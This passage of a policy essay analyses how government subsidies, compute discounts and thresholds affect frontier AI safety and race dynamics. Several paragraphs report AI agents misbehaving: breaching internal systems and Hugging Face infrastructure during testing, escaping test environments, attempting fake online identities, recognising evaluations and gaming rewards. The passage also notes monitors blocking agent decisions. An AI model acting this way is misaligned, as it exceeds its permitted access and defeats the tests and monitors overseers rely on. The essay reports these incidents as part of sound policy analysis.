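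A discount limited to safety work keeps most of its value when compute is scarce, for the same reason. Safety took 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July. Even if it took that share of all compute everywhere, a 10 percent discount on it would raise the market price by only about half a percent, and safety teams would keep the other nine and a half points. The difficulty is that developers may relabel ordinary research as safety work, which scarcity makes more tempting.

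### More capability from the same compute

The race model defines performance as v = By^γ, where y is compute and B is the developer's productivity, which stays fixed. Real developers' productivity rises every year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to a report on Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

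Gains in algorithmic efficiency matter more for safety than the price of compute does. With an elasticity of one half, a sixfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as multiplying B by about 2.4. In the invented race with a trade-off of 1, where cheaper compute had no effect, that gain raises the risk of disaster from 36 to 49 percent if safety methods don't improve as well, even though developers respond by raising safety's share of their compute from 48 to 68 percent. If safety methods also improved by a factor of 2.4, the risk would stay at 36 percent. A government can use the condition τ > α/γ to predict the effect of a change in price, but a year of new algorithms can outweigh that effect.

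Compute still matters, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, the 2 percent of extra compute in the scarcity example would speed software progress by about 0.9 percent if all of it went to research. Tadepalli also argues that a company will buy more compute for its researchers as they become more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's own share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise model algorithmic progress as dependent on compute spending.

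The two are hard to separate, because some algorithms give large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Cheap compute would then make existing ideas more valuable as well as helping researchers find new ones.

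Training compute fails as a way to decide which models are dangerous. A government that attached safety conditions only to models above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says a threshold at that level also left out the models behind a July security incident, and that the company has proposed 10²⁵ instead.

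OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that this measure excludes the effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model later learns by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on a capability index to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to maximise its score rather than do the intended task. A subsidy contract that paid developers to stay within such a limit would create the same incentive.

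### What buyers choose and what they can't see

In the invented market, a customer buys if the price is low enough. Buyers of frontier AI also care how good the model is, and many use several models at once. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from different developers. For routine jobs, such a customer can send each request to the cheapest model that is good enough, which is close to price competition between nearly identical products. For the hardest jobs, only one or two models may be good enough.

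No single subsidy suits both markets. Under price competition, the earlier formula gave a subsidy of 30 dollars for products that were half alike (e = 0.5) but only 6 dollars for products that were nearly the same (e = 0.9), as in routine service. If the government paid 30 dollars in both markets, the price of routine service would fall to about 18 dollars, less than half of what it costs to provide.

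When quality wins customers, a sales subsidy also raises the reward for having the better model, an effect the output formula omits. In the market with quantity competition and no harm, an extra customer at the going price is worth 20 dollars to a developer without the subsidy and 30 dollars with the full subsidy. This gives developers more reason to improve their products, and the obvious way for a frontier developer to do that is to train a stronger model sooner.

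Sometimes price has little effect on sales. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a release that the government wanted to restrict, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes companies choosing which security firms may use their most capable hacking models. Suppose safety rules limit each of the two invented developers to 15 million units a month, sold at 70 dollars each. A 30-dollar subsidy then costs taxpayers 900 million dollars a month and adds no sales, and it shouldn't add any if the cap is justified.

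Customers also can't reward safety they can't see, and even developers find it hard to see. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company relies on proxies, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one comparison, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the published scores overstate or understate a model's safety.

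If customers are uninformed about safety, the government should repay a larger share of safety costs, as the earlier comparison of informed and uninformed customers showed. Paying for measured results looked much cheaper in the contract example, but it depends on tests that the models may recognise as tests.

### Models that nobody buys

The strongest models may have no customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) describes one such system, "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and which the company had no plan to release.

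A developer that uses a model internally instead of selling it receives no per-sale subsidy, and it doesn't need one. A developer that sells to the public holds back output to keep its price up, but it has no reason to limit its own use, so it uses the model until another unit is worth no more than it costs. The mark-up term therefore drops out of s = bq − (1 − φ)h(x), leaving only the deduction for outside harm. In the earlier example with two payments, the government paid the developer 25 dollars for each unit sold. If internal use were equally dangerous per unit, the government would instead charge the developer 5 dollars for each unit it used itself.

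Measuring that use would be possible but awkward. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a working year. A model that no outsider can buy has no list price, so a developer charged by value would name a low one. Activity is easier to count. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) says that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, and that its live monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000. There were over a billion decisions, so the monitors blocked more than 21,000, though many of those may have been harmless.

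A sales subsidy can still reduce internal use when chips are scarce. Suppose an hour of computing earns 3 dollars from customers and is worth 4 dollars to the developer's own researchers. A subsidy of 2 dollars per hour sold raises the revenue from customers to 5 dollars, so the developer sells the hour and research slows a little. A general compute discount doesn't cause this shift because it applies to both uses. Over a longer period, the sales subsidy also brings in money that the developer can spend on more research, so it is uncertain whether the subsidy slows research or speeds it up overall.

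The welfare formula also omits benefits to people who bought nothing. For example, consumer surplus doesn't count what they gain from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mills traces to an unreleased research version of Claude. A government could reasonably pay for discoveries like that, with safety conditions on the work behind them, regardless of the number of units sold.

### Harm without a sale

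The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so they don't fit a model in which harm per unit sold is h(x) and a developer with no sales does no harm. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported agents getting out of the companies' test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

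Gan more usefully divides this danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how much capability the developer gains. The baseline assumes that each accounts for half of the danger at full speed and that neither rises with sales. A payment for deployment affects step hazard only if it changes how fast developers train, while cheap compute can affect it directly.

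When some harm comes from testing and internal use, the repayment in the safety formulas needs less correction than the sales payment. Suppose these activities caused half of the harm in the two-developer example. One more sale would then add only half as much harm, so the deduction from the sales payment would fall from 5 dollars to about 2.50. The government would still repay half of the safety bill. A regulator that kept deducting 5 dollars would discourage useful sales without making the tests any safer.

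Repayment works poorly when one disaster would harm everyone. Suppose it would cost each of three developers 1 trillion dollars and everyone else 27 trillion. Each developer bears one thirtieth of the total, so under the formula the government repays 97 percent of each developer's safety spending. At that rate, a developer would pay almost nothing for research it relabelled as safety work, and would have little reason to look for the cheapest way to make a system safe. The formula is still correct under its own assumptions, but I doubt that any auditor could protect a scheme with such a high rate from abuse, and direct rules on training and testing seem better for this kind of harm.

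### Followers, foreign rivals and a moving target

The economic models assume a fixed set of developers, and most assume that subsidies go to all of them or to a chosen one. Frontier companies also have close followers abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind public American models, and perhaps another two months behind unreleased ones. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to learn from.

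Matching an existing model costs a follower little because the compute required falls so fast. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a follower seven months behind needs between a fifth and an eleventh of the leader's training compute, and a subsidy that gave American developers 2 percent more compute would add two or three days to their lead.

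If a leading developer accepts money to hold back a dangerous capability, the delay will be limited unless its restraint also slows the followers. ChinaTalk argues that it often would. If American companies held their models for six more months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might barely change. Subsidies conditional on slower release are therefore less risky for the lead than they first appear. The politics may be harder, because a subsidy justified by foreign competition has no natural stopping point if no lead is ever enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

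Government payments are less effective for open-weight models. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, there is no seller to pay per unit and often no one with the money to cover an accident. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A government can still pay for safety work before release, and that work protects every derivative whose makers keep it in place.

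Finally, the regulator in a two-stage game knows the technology and sets its support once. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, finds that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold between annual budgets. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter tasks and slower growth, because real work is messier than a benchmark. But even in OpenAI's internal figures, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. An annual review would be slow on either measure. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month takeoff.

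The regulator may also lack the facts it needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the central estimate left unredacted was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details could show other developers how to go faster. A government could make confidential access to the redacted details a condition of support.

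Support set as a share of costs, such as repaying half of a safety bill, adjusts automatically when costs change, while a payment in dollars per unit has to be revised each time. The table shows the same test for the other results.

| Assumption that fails | What survives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit has a constant cost and training is free | A subsidy can still bring a high price closer to running cost | It can attract a developer whose training costs more than its sales are worth, or pay for sham sales |
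| Suppliers can provide any amount of compute | A discount on safety work alone reaches developers almost whole | A general discount mostly raises the price of chips |
| Compute determines capability | More research compute still speeds progress | Better algorithms can outweigh the effect of compute prices, and compute thresholds miss capable models |
| Customers compare prices and can judge safety | The government should repay the share of harm that developers don't bear | That share is larger, and one sales payment can't suit both routine and difficult work |
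| Developers sell everything their models produce | Repaying safety costs still works | Internal use calls for a charge where sales might deserve a subsidy |
| Harm rises with sales | The repayment formula holds | The deduction from the sales payment is wrong, and repayment for shared disasters comes close to 100 percent |
| Rivals and technology stay the same | Payments set as a share of cost keep their value | Dollar amounts go out of date, and one developer's restraint may last only as long as its lead |
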